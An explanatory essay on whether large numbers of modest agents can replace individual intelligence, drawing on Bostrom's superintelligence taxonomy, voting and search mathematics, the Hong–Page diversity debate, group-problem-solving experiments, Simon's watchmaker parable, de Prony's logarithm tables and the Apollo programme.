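# Whether many modest agents can replace individual intelligence, and what ant colonies show

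## The claim that numbers can replace intelligence

Some problems seem to need a very intelligent mind, while large numbers of ordinary minds have solved others that look just as hard. Biologists see this contrast in insect societies, economists see it in firms, and AI researchers now see it in groups of software agents that work together. Bank Underground's *The gathering swarm* (2025) takes the optimistic view that general machine intelligence could emerge from interactions among many agents, each specialised in a narrow task, and it cites ant colonies as a natural precedent. Sceptics reply that some problems can be solved only by a mind that can hold the whole problem at once, and that adding lesser minds does not produce one.

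The evidence on whether numbers can replace intelligence is mixed. Engineers of ordinary professional ability built most of the rockets of the Apollo programme, which first landed people on the Moon in 1969. Each knew part of the machine, and nobody could have built all of it alone.

Albert Einstein developed general relativity, his theory of gravity, mostly by himself and completed it in 1915. AISafety.info, an introductory site about AI risk, suggests that ten thousand average physicists working together would probably not have found it.

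The last case is the ant *colony*, a group of social insects, mostly sterile workers, that lives and reproduces as a unit. Ants work together to carry home loads that no single ant could move, and Yong (2013), in *Madness of Crowds*, lists gardens, livestock and living rafts among the other things that require a colony. Moving a heavy load takes strength as well as judgement, so it proves little about intelligence. The Weizmann Institute's *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans* describes more relevant experiments, in which ants and people face the same geometric puzzle.

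### What the claim is

A *modest agent* is a problem-solver that could not solve the problem in question alone. Whether an agent is modest therefore depends on the problem. Einstein was a modest agent for the problem of building a Moon rocket, as was every engineer who worked on one, though many of those engineers could design a fuel valve alone. *Raw intelligence* is the problem-solving ability of a single mind working alone. *Parallelism* is many agents working on one problem at the same time. The *substitution claim* is that enough modest agents, suitably organised, can do what one far more intelligent agent can do.

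Groups can do more work, and more kinds of work, than an individual, but neither fact shows that numbers can replace intelligence. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*, a survey of how groups compare with individuals, gives the example of ten therapists, who can see ten times as many patients as one. None of their work is too hard for a single therapist. A hospital offers more kinds of treatment than any one doctor could learn, but each treatment is still something an individual can master.

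AI Impacts also finds that groups often beat individuals in head-to-head tests. However, the groups and individuals in those tests have similar average intelligence, so the results don't show whether numbers can replace intelligence. Testing that would require a group to compete against an individual more able than any of its members.

### The argument and its premises

Set out as an argument, the substitution claim rests on four premises:

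1. The problem divides into parts within a modest agent's reach.
2. Finding the division does not take a mind that grasps the whole.
3. The cost of checking and combining the parts does not outgrow the gain.
4. The chain of dependent steps is short enough.

Therefore enough modest agents suffice.

Premise 1 is about *decomposition*, dividing a problem into parts that agents can work on separately and then put together. Modest agents must be able to solve every part. If the other parts depend on one insight that no agent can reach, it doesn't help that those parts are easy. That insight may require a new *representation*, a concept or notation in which a mind can hold and manipulate an idea. If no modest agent could form or learn that representation, adding more agents of the same kind would not help the group solve the problem.

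Premise 2 can itself depend on raw intelligence. If a chief designer must understand an entire machine before she can divide the work into jobs, the group has one exceptional member, and everyone else extends what she can do. Numbers have not replaced intelligence in that case, however large the group is. But the division may also come from tradition, trial and error or, among insects, natural selection, and in those cases it is less obvious that any mind had to understand the whole.

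Premise 3 depends on whether the group has a *checker* and on how much *coordination overhead* it has. A checker is any person, test or procedure that can tell a right answer from a wrong one without having found the right one. For example, people can see an engine fail on a test stand without knowing how to design a better one. Coordination overhead is the effort agents spend informing, waiting for and agreeing with one another. If each new agent adds more coordination than useful work, the group gets less done as it grows.

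Premise 4 limits *serial depth*, the length of the longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. Forty such steps take forty steps' worth of time, however many people are available, so "short enough" means short enough for the time available. A group with no deadline could work through a very long chain over generations, provided its members were capable of each step.

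The four premises together support the conclusion, but the conclusion could be true without them. For example, a group that cannot divide a problem may still find the answer by chance if it attempts the whole problem many times. So when a premise fails for a problem, the argument fails for that problem, but a large group might still solve it in some other way.

### A strong reading and a weak one

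On the strong reading, enough modest agents, suitably organised, could solve any problem that a far more intelligent agent can solve. The weak reading claims this for only some problems. On both readings, the number of agents needed can depend on the problem.

A single counterexample would disprove the strong reading, that enough modest agents can replace individual intelligence on any problem. The weak reading, that they can do so on some problems, is almost certainly true, since companies design every part of a smartphone, which no individual could do. It is unclear which problems the weak reading covers and how many modest agents it takes to replace one brilliant one. The weak reading holds whether the number is five, which may be worthwhile, or a trillion, which is useless.

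The human brain makes the strong reading easier to defend than it may seem. The blog post *Collective Intelligence* (2010) distinguishes ordinary group intelligence from a rarer type, in which the collective creates knowledge that none of its elements creates, and gives a person's own brain as the example. Neurons receive signals and pass them on, and no single neuron contains a step of the reasoning. So in at least one case, a huge number of very simple units does amount to an intelligent mind.

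A commenter on the AISafety.info article argues that minds working in parallel without communicating gain only from random differences between them, but that a clever enough organisation of human-level minds might emulate a greater mind. The commenter concedes that it is unclear how far anyone could push this. A crude version is certainly possible in principle, because people with pencil and paper can carry out any computer program one instruction at a time. A crowd that had the program of a superior mind could execute it this way.

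This is sound as far as it goes, but it doesn't explain how the agents come to be "suitably organised". Someone or something has to supply the program, as evolution supplied the wiring of the brain. If only a superior mind could write the program for the crowd, premise 2 fails, and the crowd is just carrying out the work of somebody else's intelligence. The crowd would also be hopelessly slow, which counts against premise 4. The strong reading is worth disputing only if it requires that the modest agents, or some process without insight, be able to find the organisation for themselves.

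### Speed, numbers and quality

Much of the vocabulary for this dispute comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 5*, her notes for an online reading group, summarises the relevant chapter and takes issue with parts of it. Bostrom distinguishes three ways in which a system might greatly surpass human minds:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster.
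- A collective superintelligence consists of a large number of smaller intellects. Its overall performance across many very general domains, in the definition that EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* reproduces, "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system".
- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in kind, as humans are in comparison with other animals.

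Grace compares Bostrom's speed, collective and quality forms of superintelligence to a baker improving by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. She adds that the collective form seems out of place, because working in a group looks more like a means of becoming faster or better than a separate way of being intelligent. In Bostrom's terms, the substitution claim is that collective intelligence can replace quality intelligence.

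Bostrom himself doubts that numbers can always replace intelligence. He distinguishes a system's direct reach, the range of tasks it can carry out as it stands, from its indirect reach, which also includes whatever it could do after building something more capable. He thinks the three forms of superintelligence have the same indirect reach, since any of them could in time develop the technology to create the others. Their direct reach differs because speed is best for long sequences of steps, while numbers are best for tasks that divide into parallel parts or draw on many skills and perspectives.

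He suspects that only intelligence of higher quality could solve some problems directly. These problems would have many interdependent parts and no intermediate steps that anyone could verify separately, or they would need concepts too deep for existing minds to discover or use. Premises 1 and 3 of the argument above fail for such problems.

The claim that numbers can replace intelligence is about direct reach, or what the agents can do themselves, so equal indirect reach doesn't support it. Suppose a society of modest agents spends a century building a superior mind, which then solves the problem in an afternoon. The society has its answer, but only because it stopped relying on numbers and used the superior mind instead.

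One of Bostrom's thought experiments invites a similar confusion. He imagines a planet with our technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion has the ability of a Newton or an Einstein, about 700,000 such people are alive there. Science on that planet would presumably advance much faster, but the geniuses would do the decisive work. The larger population helps by producing more geniuses, and the thought experiment doesn't show what everyone else could achieve together.

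Adding more scientists may do little to increase the rate of discovery. In the discussion under Grace's notes, the commenter Phil Goetz pointed out that Europe in 1700 had fewer than 200 million people and a tiny fraction of today's intellectuals, but still had Newton. Using four lists of significant advances, he calculated that advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably rose by about as much. He attributed this to organisation, arguing that a scientific community can absorb only a limited number of discoveries, however many it makes.

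Others in the thread replied that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries. One, who had worked on graphene, said each of his experiments had to be far more complicated than the last. Goetz had not put his analysis online, and the decline he reported fits either explanation, so it is at best a reason not to assume that output rises in proportion to headcount.

Grace adds a comparison of speed with numbers. Having more agents helps only where a task splits into parallel parts, brings more communication overhead, and cannot produce a single agent as fast as a comparable fast mind. She infers that a comparably fast single mind can do anything a collective can do, at least as well. For example, a mind that runs a thousand times faster than a person's could do the jobs of a thousand people one after another, without having to coordinate with anyone.

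Many agents cannot always replace one faster agent. A person working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, but ten people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one, unless they had some clever way to complement each other.

She herself raises the counterexample that groups often contain people with different knowledge and approaches, and may therefore think more productively than any single person could. She then discounts it because one fast system could also try different approaches at different times. That reply is more convincing for approaches than for knowledge. A fast mind can change its method at will, but it knows metallurgy only if it has learned it. A thousandfold speed-up does leave plenty of time for reading, but it may not supply a talent or habit of mind that the sped-up person lacks and a mixed group might have.

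If Grace is broadly right, her comparison gives a simple test for the substitution claim. The test is whether one of a thousand modest agents, given a thousand years, good notes and undiminished interest, could solve a problem that all thousand are supposed to solve in a year. If that one would still fail, the thousand will fail too, unless the differences among them make up the shortfall. One engineer could conceivably work through the subsystems of a rocket on those terms, but it is much harder to say whether an average physicist would arrive at a new theory of gravity. The test applies only to thinking, since no amount of extra time would let one ant lift the colony's load.

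### Institutions that already exceed any individual

In a November 2025 talk covered in Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, E. Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, said that superintelligence has been around for thousands of years in the form of corporations, democracies, religions and cultures, all of which have capabilities that humans lack on their own. In *AGIs as collectives* (2020), Richard Ngo argues that if many AI agents cooperate, they will exceed the capabilities of any one of them, and that it may be useful to treat the whole group as a single intelligence. He thinks this is arguably the right large-scale view of humanity too.

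Weyl relies heavily on common knowledge, which is information that everyone has, that everyone knows everyone else has, and so on. In the story of the emperor's new clothes, each onlooker can see that the emperor is naked, but the crowd can act on this only after a child laughs aloud. His industrial example is Kaizen, the system of continuous improvement that Japanese manufacturers adopted after the Second World War. Factory workers received selected information about the wider production process and became better at improving their own step.

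The example supports the idea that modest agents can do more with better organisation, but it also somewhat weakens premise 2. Nobody can teach every line worker everything about making a car, Weyl explained, so "you have to take a bet" on which information matters most. Whoever makes that bet presumably sees more of the process than the workers do.

Several writers think "superintelligent" is the wrong word for such bodies. AISafety.info describes corporations as strong examples of collective intelligence but not as superintelligent, because no number of employees could write an operating system in a minute or play great chess at one second a move. Grace notices the same slowness in organisations generally. When someone steals chewing gum from the retailer Target, an employee can react at once, but the company as a whole does no new thinking. It did that months or years earlier, when it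 set up the procedures and incentives that put the employee there.

The essay *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity* argues that organisations have intelligence, since economists routinely model them as having preferences and they are effective at achieving their aims. It also reports an objection from Luke Muehlhauser, a writer on AI risk, that organisations are less versatile than human beings and so should not count as intelligent.

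A commenter on the AI Impacts survey proposed a stricter test. A grandmaster who thinks he has spotted a mistake by a modern chess program should conclude that he has misunderstood the move. Corporations don't warrant that deference, because outsiders see corporate errors that persist for years, and the share price often jumps when the chief executive responsible leaves. Another commenter replied that this sort of efficiency is relative to whoever is judging. That is fair, but corporations still fail the test because some outsiders judge them correctly.

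Part of this disagreement is over the meaning of a word. Weyl's critics do not deny that institutions do things no member could do alone. This supports the weak reading but not the strong one, because institutions also recruit the most able people they can find, and their successes reflect both numbers and talent. For example, the success of a company with a few brilliant designers and ten thousand other employees is poor evidence of what those ten thousand would have achieved without the designers.

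## What many independent attempts and votes can achieve

The effect of numbers is easiest to distinguish from the effects of talent and management in a crowd with almost no organisation. Its members can each attempt the whole problem separately or vote on an answer. Probability theory gives fairly exact results for both methods.

### Many attempts at the whole problem

Suppose that an agent working alone solves a problem with probability p, and that N such agents try it independently of one another. Each fails with probability 1 − p, so the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

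1 − (1 − p)^N

If each agent has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of success, a thousand agents have a 63% chance of at least one success, and about 3,000 have a 95% chance. When each agent's chance of success, p, is small, a 95% chance takes roughly 3/p agents. AI researchers calculate the chance of at least one success the same way when they draw many answers from one language model.

If p is zero, the formula gives zero for any number of agents. An agent's p is zero if it cannot form a concept the answer requires. A tiny p is not much better in practice. If p is one in a trillion, the group would need three trillion members, far more than the number of people who have ever lived.

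The group also needs a checker. Three thousand agents hand in 3,000 answers, of which about three are right. If nobody can tell which three, the group has to pick at random, and its chance of being right is one in a thousand, the same as a single agent's. A combination lock is an ideal checker because it opens only for the right number. A checker that lets through 1% of wrong answers would pass about 30 of them along with the three right ones, so an answer that passed would be right only one time in eleven, and adding more agents would not improve those odds.

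*The more the merrier?* studied people who work separately and then pool their answers. It found that large groups might not be preferable on complex problems with low "demonstrability", where it is hard to show others that a right answer is right.

A success rate of one in a thousand can mean that every agent has the same small chance of solving the problem, or that one agent in a thousand can always solve it and the rest never can. In both cases, three thousand agents drawn at random have a 95% chance of at least one success. But in the second case, adding agents helps only by making the crowd more likely to include an exceptional individual. Extra population helps in this way on Bostrom's imaginary planet, which doesn't support the claim that many modest agents can replace individual intelligence.

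### Five insights in a row

Suppose a problem needs five insights in a fixed order, and an agent finds the next one with probability 1/1,000. An isolated agent finds all five with probability (1/1,000)^5, or 10⁻¹⁵. A 95% chance of success takes about 3 × 10¹⁵ attempts, which is more than 350,000 for every person alive.

The group needs far fewer attempts if the agents work in rounds, check their findings after each round, and share the correct insight with everyone before the next one begins. All five rounds must succeed, so a 95% chance overall requires a success rate per round of the fifth root of 0.95, or about 99%. Setting 1 − 0.999^N equal to that figure gives an N of about 4,600. The same 4,600 agents can work all five rounds, so the group makes about 23,000 attempts instead of three quadrillion.

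Most of this gain depends on being able to check the proposals in each round. In a typical round, four or five agents find the right insight while nearly 4,600 others propose something else. A group that can test only the finished solution doesn't know which proposal to share, so it loses the benefit of working in rounds. This arithmetic supports Bostrom's suspicion about problems whose intermediate steps nobody can verify.

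The crowd itself mainly adds speed. One patient agent with the same checker and good notes would need about 5,000 attempts on average, or 9,200 for a 95% chance of success. The crowd uses more, 23,000, because several members often find the same insight in the same round, but it finishes in five rounds while the single agent needs thousands. This fits Grace's view that a fast enough single mind could do what a collective does.

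The hardest insight determines how many agents are needed. If each agent had a one-in-a-million chance of finding one particular insight of the five, that round alone would need about 4.6 million agents.

In real problems, a result that looks like progress can lead nowhere. *Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains* (Yahosseini and Moussaïd, 2020) used simulations and experiments to compare two methods. In one, people worked separately and the group kept the best solution. In the other, each person built on the previous person's solution. Which method did better depended on the complexity of the problem and on how much freedom individuals had in searching for a solution, which the study treats as an aspect of skill.

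### Majority votes

A group without a checker can let its members judge the answers by voting. The classic result on voting is the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, who published it in 1785. It assumes that:

- an odd number of voters choose between two options, one of which is correct;
- each voter is right with the same probability p;
- the voters' errors are independent.

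When voters choose independently between two options and each has the same probability of being right, a majority vote among three or more of them is more accurate than a single voter if that probability is above one half. The majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. If the probability is below one half, the majority is less accurate than a single voter, and its accuracy falls toward zero as more voters are added.

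If three independent voters are each right 60% of the time, all three are right 21.6% of the time and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With 101 such voters, at least 51 are right about 98% of the time. But if each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

Voting can make a group almost certain to choose the right answer even when each member is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong, but it is useless for a discovery that hardly anyone can make. If one physicist in a thousand has the right theory, the other 999 will outvote her. Having more than two options helps somewhat, because the right answer then needs only more votes than any other answer. It could win with 10% of the vote if the wrong votes were scattered widely enough. But hard problems often have a tempting wrong answer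 that attracts many of those votes.

### When voters make the same mistakes

The least realistic part of Condorcet's theorem is its assumption that voters' errors are independent. People read the same books and see the same evidence, so a question that misleads one person tends to mislead the rest. Suppose a committee faces two kinds of questions, and nobody knows in advance which kind a question is. On 80% of the questions, each member is right 90% of the time. On the other 20%, each member is right 40% of the time.

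| Voters | Right on easy questions | Right on deceptive questions | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 40.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 35.2% | 84.8% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 31.7% | 85.7% |
| 11 | over 99.9% | 24.7% | 84.9% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 2.0% | 80.4% |

Five voters do best, and 101 do barely better than one. Adding voters beyond five helps very little on the easy questions and removes the chance of a lucky right answer on the deceptive ones.

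In a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *What is optimal group size for solving hard problems?* (2018), Mirta Galesic and two colleagues argue that smaller crowds can outperform both larger crowds and individuals when most tasks are easy but a few mislead most of the group. Their examples of misleading tasks include elections with surprising outcomes and sudden turns in financial trends. They also note that committees that decide by majority vote rarely exceed 30 to 40 members.

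*Decision accuracy in complex environments is often maximized by small group sizes* (2014) reaches a similar conclusion from two models in which individuals can use several cues. In most of the modelled environments, accuracy peaked at a limited number of voters, often a small one. Small groups benefited from random variation, which sometimes kept them from being misled by a cue that many members shared.

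A large group can pick the best of several options even when no member can compare them, if the members' standards vary enough. *Nature of collective decision-making by simple yes/no decision units* (Hasegawa, Mizumoto and colleagues, 2017) simulated such a group, partly to explain how ants choose a nest. Each unit answers yes if an option's quality exceeds its own threshold, and the group chooses the option with the most yes answers. If every unit has the same threshold, two options above it get the same number of votes and the group cannot tell them apart. If the thresholds vary enough, a better option gets more votes. With 100 units for each of ten options, the group could find the best one more than 80% of the time.

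### Does diversity beat ability?

The economists Lu Hong and Scott Page (2004) make a bolder claim for mixed groups in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. They imagine an organisation that tests 1,000 applicants for work on a hard problem. It could hire the 20 highest scorers or 20 applicants chosen at random. They argue that under certain conditions "diversity trumps ability" and the random 20 will do better.

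Their main evidence is a simulation in which agents search for high values among 2,000 points on a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. An agent is a list of three step sizes, such as 1, 4 and 11. It checks the points that many places ahead, moves whenever it finds a higher value, and stops when none of its three steps leads to one. Agents in a group take turns, each starting where the last one stopped, until they reach a point where none of them can find a higher value.

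With step sizes of up to 12, the ten best agents scored 92.56 as a group, averaged over 50 trials, and ten random agents scored 94.53. With step sizes of up to 20, the scores were 93.52 and 96.08. The best agents tended to have similar lists of step sizes, so they got stuck in the same places. The gap narrowed in groups of 20 agents because the best agents were then more varied.

The random group also easily beat the best individual. In one run its members averaged 85.6 alone and scored 94.7 together, while the best agent scored 87.3. But the worst agent in the whole pool scored 84.3, only 3.0 below the best, and every agent could see the true value of each point it examined. The simulation therefore provides little evidence about whether a group could replace a far more able individual, or how it would manage if its members could not recognise an improvement.

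Hong and Page also prove a theorem, which assumes that:

- an agent never moves to a worse solution, and running the same agent again changes nothing;
- every agent fails to find the best solution from at least one starting point;
- for every solution except the best, some agent in the pool moves on from it;
- one agent performs better on average than all the others.

According to the theorem, if agents are drawn at random from this pool, with repeats allowed, then with probability one there are sizes N₁ and N, with N larger, such that N₁ randomly drawn agents outperform the best N₁ from a separate random draw of N. In the proof, a large enough random group always reaches the best solution because, for any other solution, it includes an agent who can improve on it. The best N₁ from a very large draw are all copies of the single best agent, so they fail wherever that agent fails.

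Page later wrote that the claim was true "just as 1 + 1 = 2 is true". The mathematician Abigail Thompson replied in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem is false as stated and trivial once corrected. It is false because an agent may move from one solution to another that is no better. In her counterexample, two solutions are equally good, and all three agents together do no better than the best one alone. Ruling out ties repairs the theorem, but then its assumptions already guarantee that the whole pool succeeds and that the best agent sometimes fails.

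Thompson uses a die to explain the role of the copies, with each face standing for one of six agents. Fifty throws will almost certainly pick every agent at least once. Ten thousand throws will pick the best agent more than 50 times, so the "best fifty" are 50 copies of it. An employer, by contrast, cannot hire the same applicant 50 times. Thompson says that ten copies of one algorithm set to paint a house would paint the same wall ten times.

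Hong and Page partly anticipated this complaint in their 2004 paper. They wrote that the identical agents are an artefact of a simplified version of the theorem, and that in the general version the best agents are similar but not identical. This answers the objection about copies better than the charge of triviality, because the theorem still assumes that some agent can always make progress, which is usually in doubt when a group is stuck on a hard problem.

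In *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, Romaniega (2023) agrees with Thompson. He identifies ten assumptions behind the result, including an unlimited supply of copies, and proves an opposing theorem in which ability beats diversity under assumptions he considers more realistic.

The dispute over the simulation is less one-sided. Thompson reproduced its results but attributed them to randomness, which computer scientists have long known can improve a search. The groups she built to be as diverse as possible scored below the median of 200 random groups. Romaniega notes that replies to Thompson have concentrated on the simulation. In one of them, the philosopher Daniel Singer defended diversity as the explanation for the results.

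Her test is weakened by its reliance on Hong and Page's own measure of diversity. That measure compares two agents' lists position by position, so it treats the lists 5, 6, 9 and 9, 5, 6 as completely different, although both agents take the same three steps. A group can therefore get the maximum diversity score without searching much new ground. This makes her test stronger evidence against the measure than against the idea that different approaches help.

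The randomness of the values may matter more than either side's account of the groups. Neighbouring points have unrelated values, so there is little for an expert to know. In *Diversity and Democracy*, Holman, Berger and colleagues argue against treating the simulation's best performers as experts. In a separate study, the same researchers and a colleague changed only the values, making them vary more smoothly, and groups of the best performers then beat random groups. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* likewise lists a rugged enough landscape, one with many separate peaks, among the conditions under which random groups are more diverse than groups of experts.

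Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) replicated the models in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that the models give no reliable evidence of when. The earlier research summarised in *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* gives a rough guide, with diversity mattering more for estimating quantities and individual ability more for difficult technical or mathematical problems.

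### Groups against their best member

Experiments with people avoid some of these difficulties if they use the right comparison. A group of three will often beat an average individual because it is more likely to include somebody good. Psychologists therefore compare the group's result with the best result from a "nominal group" of three people who work separately. If the real group does better, its members have gained something by working together.

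Patrick Laughlin and three colleagues made this comparison in *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006), an experiment with 760 students, according to a digest by the British Psychological Society. The experimenter secretly assigned the digits 0 to 9 to the letters A to J. On each trial, the solvers proposed a sum such as A + B and heard the answer in letters, perhaps F. They then guessed the value of a letter and learned whether they were right. They tried to work out the whole code in as few trials as possible.

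Groups of three, four and five needed fewer trials than the best of an equal number of individuals working alone. Pairs did worse than these larger groups, but groups of four and five did no better than groups of three.

Wiley and Jensen (2006), in *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two*, gave the same task to 90 students, a third working alone, a third in pairs and a third in trios. Trios needed 6.7 trials on average, compared with 8.5 for the best of three individuals. Pairs needed 8.87, which was no better than the best of two individuals. The trios seem to have gained by checking one another's ideas. Only 20% of trios proposed an equation they had already tried, compared with 53% of pairs and 60% of individuals, but with just ten trios this difference was not statistically significant.

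In these experiments, groups did modestly better than their best member. But the best of three psychology students is not an exceptional mind, so the experiments have the same limitation as the tests that AI Impacts surveyed.

Working in a group can also help for reasons that have little to do with combining ideas. Sehner, Willems and colleagues (2022), in *Problem-solving in groups of common marmosets (Callithrix jacchus)*, gave 25 small monkeys four food puzzles, each of which one animal could solve alone. Two of the animals tested alone solved the hardest puzzle, once each, while eight of those tested in groups solved it a total of 51 times. The animals in groups kept trying for longer, especially after they had seen another succeed. In the formula for repeated attempts, company raised p for each animal, so a calculation based on the success rate of isolated animals would have underestimated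 the group.

Groups do less well when a right answer is harder to recognise. In *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, an earlier study from Laughlin's group, four people working together tried to infer a general rule from examples. They were as good as the best of four individuals at rejecting hypotheses that didn't fit the evidence, but only as good as the second best at identifying the correct rule. A single example can refute a rule, but several wrong rules may fit every example so far, so a member who has found the right one may be unable to prove it to the others.

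## Dividing a task among people who do not grasp the whole: rocket building

Laughlin's students all worked on the whole problem, so each group needed at least one member who could see the answer. Dividing the problem relaxes that requirement, because each person needs to solve only a part. But a project can satisfy premise 1, that a suitable division exists, and still fail premise 2 because only an exceptionally intelligent person could find that division.

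### Two watchmakers

The economist Herbert Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, explained the advantage of dividing work with a parable about two watchmakers, Hora, who prospers, and Tempus, who loses his shop. Both make watches of about 1,000 parts, and both often have to stop to answer the telephone. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora builds sub-assemblies of ten parts that hold together, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. After an interruption, he has to rejoin only the few pieces he was working on.

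Simon supposed that the telephone has a 1% chance of ringing each time a watchmaker adds a part. Tempus finishes a watch only if he adds 1,000 parts in a row without a call, which has a probability of 0.99^1000, or about 44 in a million. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies for each watch (100 small ones, ten larger ones and the watch itself), but he gets through each without a call about 90% of the time. Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long as Hora to make a watch.

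That figure is about twice too high, as Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, explains in notes for a computer engineering course at MIT. Simon counted the work lost per interruption when he needed the work lost per finished assembly. In the corrected version, p is the chance of an interruption at each step, so adding a part takes T = 1/(1 − p) tries on average. Before each try, the watchmaker must have rebuilt everything up to that point. If S_k is the expected number of steps needed to assemble k parts, then:

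S_k = T + T × S_(k−1), with S_0 = 0

This adds up to T + T² + … + T^k. When p is 0.01, Tempus needs 2,316,257 steps for a watch and Hora needs 1,174, so Hora is 1,973 times as fast. Working nonstop at one step per second, Hora would finish in 20 minutes and Tempus in 27 days.

Stable sub-assemblies help much more when interruptions are common. If the chance of an interruption falls to one in a thousand, the same formula gives about 1,720 steps for Tempus and 1,116 for Hora, who is then only one and a half times as fast. In a real project, interruptions would include mistakes, broken parts and staff who leave.

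Hora works alone, but his method would suit a group. A hundred people could build the hundred small assemblies at the same time, and each would need to understand only ten parts. Tempus could not share his work this way because nothing he makes holds together until the watch is complete.

Simon applied the same reasoning to searching for an answer. Suppose a safe has ten dials with 100 settings each. A burglar trying combinations blindly would need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at the right setting, he would need about 500. The clicks serve the same purpose as the checks between rounds in the calculation about five insights. They let someone who doesn't understand locks open the safe, but only because the right setting of one dial doesn't depend on the others.

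### Systems that almost come apart

Few real systems separate as cleanly as the dials. Simon calls a system *nearly decomposable* if the interactions between its parts are weak but not negligible. Each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run they affect it only in aggregate, so a summary of their behavior is enough to predict it.

His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, good insulation between the rooms, and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, temperatures within each room even out in a few hours, while differences between rooms last for days. An observer can then track the remaining slow changes as well with one thermometer per room as with one per cubicle.

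Most companies have a similar structure. Employees deal constantly with their own department and need only summaries from the rest. Near-decomposability matters for premise 2 because whoever coordinates such a project may be able to work from the summaries.

Simon acknowledges that nearly decomposable systems are "vanishingly few" among all thinkable systems, but he finds them everywhere in nature and society. He explains this by how long complex things take to form. Like Hora's watches, systems with stable intermediate stages form quickly, while most others never get finished.

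This gives good reason to expect organisms and institutions to divide into parts, since they survived such a process. It gives much less reason to expect the same of a problem given to a group. An unexplained measurement in physics, for example, was not selected for being easy to divide.

Saltzer notes that Simon's paper contains no arguments against hierarchy, then gives several himself. One is that the correct arrangement may be hard to find among thousands of equally plausible wrong ones. In Simon's parable, Hora designed his watch in sub-assemblies before the first phone call interrupted him, and Simon doesn't say how Hora worked out which parts belonged together.

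### De Prony's logarithm tables

In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony divided a large mathematical task among people who mostly knew little mathematics. Revolutionary France was adopting decimal measures, including a decimal division of the right angle, and surveyors needed new tables of trigonometric functions and logarithms. Logarithms let people multiply large numbers by adding smaller ones. In 1793 the government asked de Prony, who ran the national land survey, to produce the most accurate tables ever made.

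He took the idea for his organisation from Adam Smith's account of a pin factory, in which each worker performs one small operation. In *Baron De Prony's Description of the Construction of Mathematical Tables*, he recalls spending a few days in the country planning his new "manufacture". Charles Babbage, the English pioneer of calculating machines, later described its three sections in a letter:

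- Five or six mathematicians of the highest merit, including de Prony and Adrien-Marie Legendre, chose the formulas.
- Seven or eight skilled calculators used the formulas to work out starting numbers, and compared the results that came back.
- Between 60 and 80 people, few of whom knew more than the first rules of arithmetic, completed the tables by adding and subtracting.

The number in the third section is doubtful. The survey office's payroll for late 1795 lists only 18 people as computers and checkers, and probably no more than about 25 ever worked on the tables at once.

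The method of differences made this division possible. Babbage demonstrated his own machine with the formula x² + x + 41, which shows how the method works. Starting from x = 0, the formula gives 41, 43, 47, 53 and 61. The gaps between these values are 2, 4, 6 and 8, increasing by 2 each time. A person who knows only the starting value, the first gap and the constant increase can extend the table indefinitely without multiplying or seeing the formula. She adds 2 to the last gap, then adds the new gap to the last value.

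The gaps between logarithms are less regular, but over a short stretch, taking differences of differences several times leaves numbers that barely change. De Prony's staff used five orders of differences for most of the logarithms. The skilled calculators supplied new starting numbers every 200 entries, which stopped small errors from building up.

The staff computed everything twice, independently, and the skilled calculators compared the two sets of results. This check works well as long as the errors in the two sets are independent. Babbage warned that people who work separately from the same faulty printed table will make the same errors, so their results will agree. Condorcet's voters have the same problem when they all read the same misleading evidence.

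The finished tables filled 17 folio volumes, and the logarithms of numbers alone ran to about eight million figures. People who could never have derived the formulas produced most of those figures, so the project satisfies premise 1. It is poor evidence for premise 2, because some of the best mathematicians in France divided up the work.

Those mathematicians could also have calculated any single entry themselves, but they didn't have time to calculate them all. In this respect, the third section resembles the ten therapists in AI Impacts' example. Babbage thought a machine could replace the whole section, reducing the workforce for such tables from 96 people to 12. In *On the economy of machinery and manufactures*, he concludes that dividing mental labour lets an employer buy exactly as much skill as each process requires. This saves the mathematicians' time, but someone still has to work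 out the mathematics.

### How Apollo divided the work

The Apollo programme was far larger, and much more of its work required judgement. ClearanceJobs' *How Government Contractors Helped Send a Man to the Moon* (2019) cites a NASA spokesperson's figures of 33,200 federal employees and 377,000 contractors for the mid-1960s, so more than nine in ten worked outside the agency. They included seamstresses and secretaries as well as engineers and scientists, according to the Associated Press.

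The main division of work followed the vehicle's physical structure. Boeing built the first stage of the Saturn V rocket, North American Aviation the second and Douglas the third. IBM built the ring of guidance equipment above them. North American also built the craft that carried the astronauts to lunar orbit and back, and Grumman built the lander.

Engineers specified what had to match wherever two of these parts met, such as bolt positions, loads, voltages and signals. A contractor that kept to those specifications could change the inside of its own part without consulting the others. Grumman's engineers needed to know how the lander would dock with the main craft, but not how the main craft's heat shield worked.

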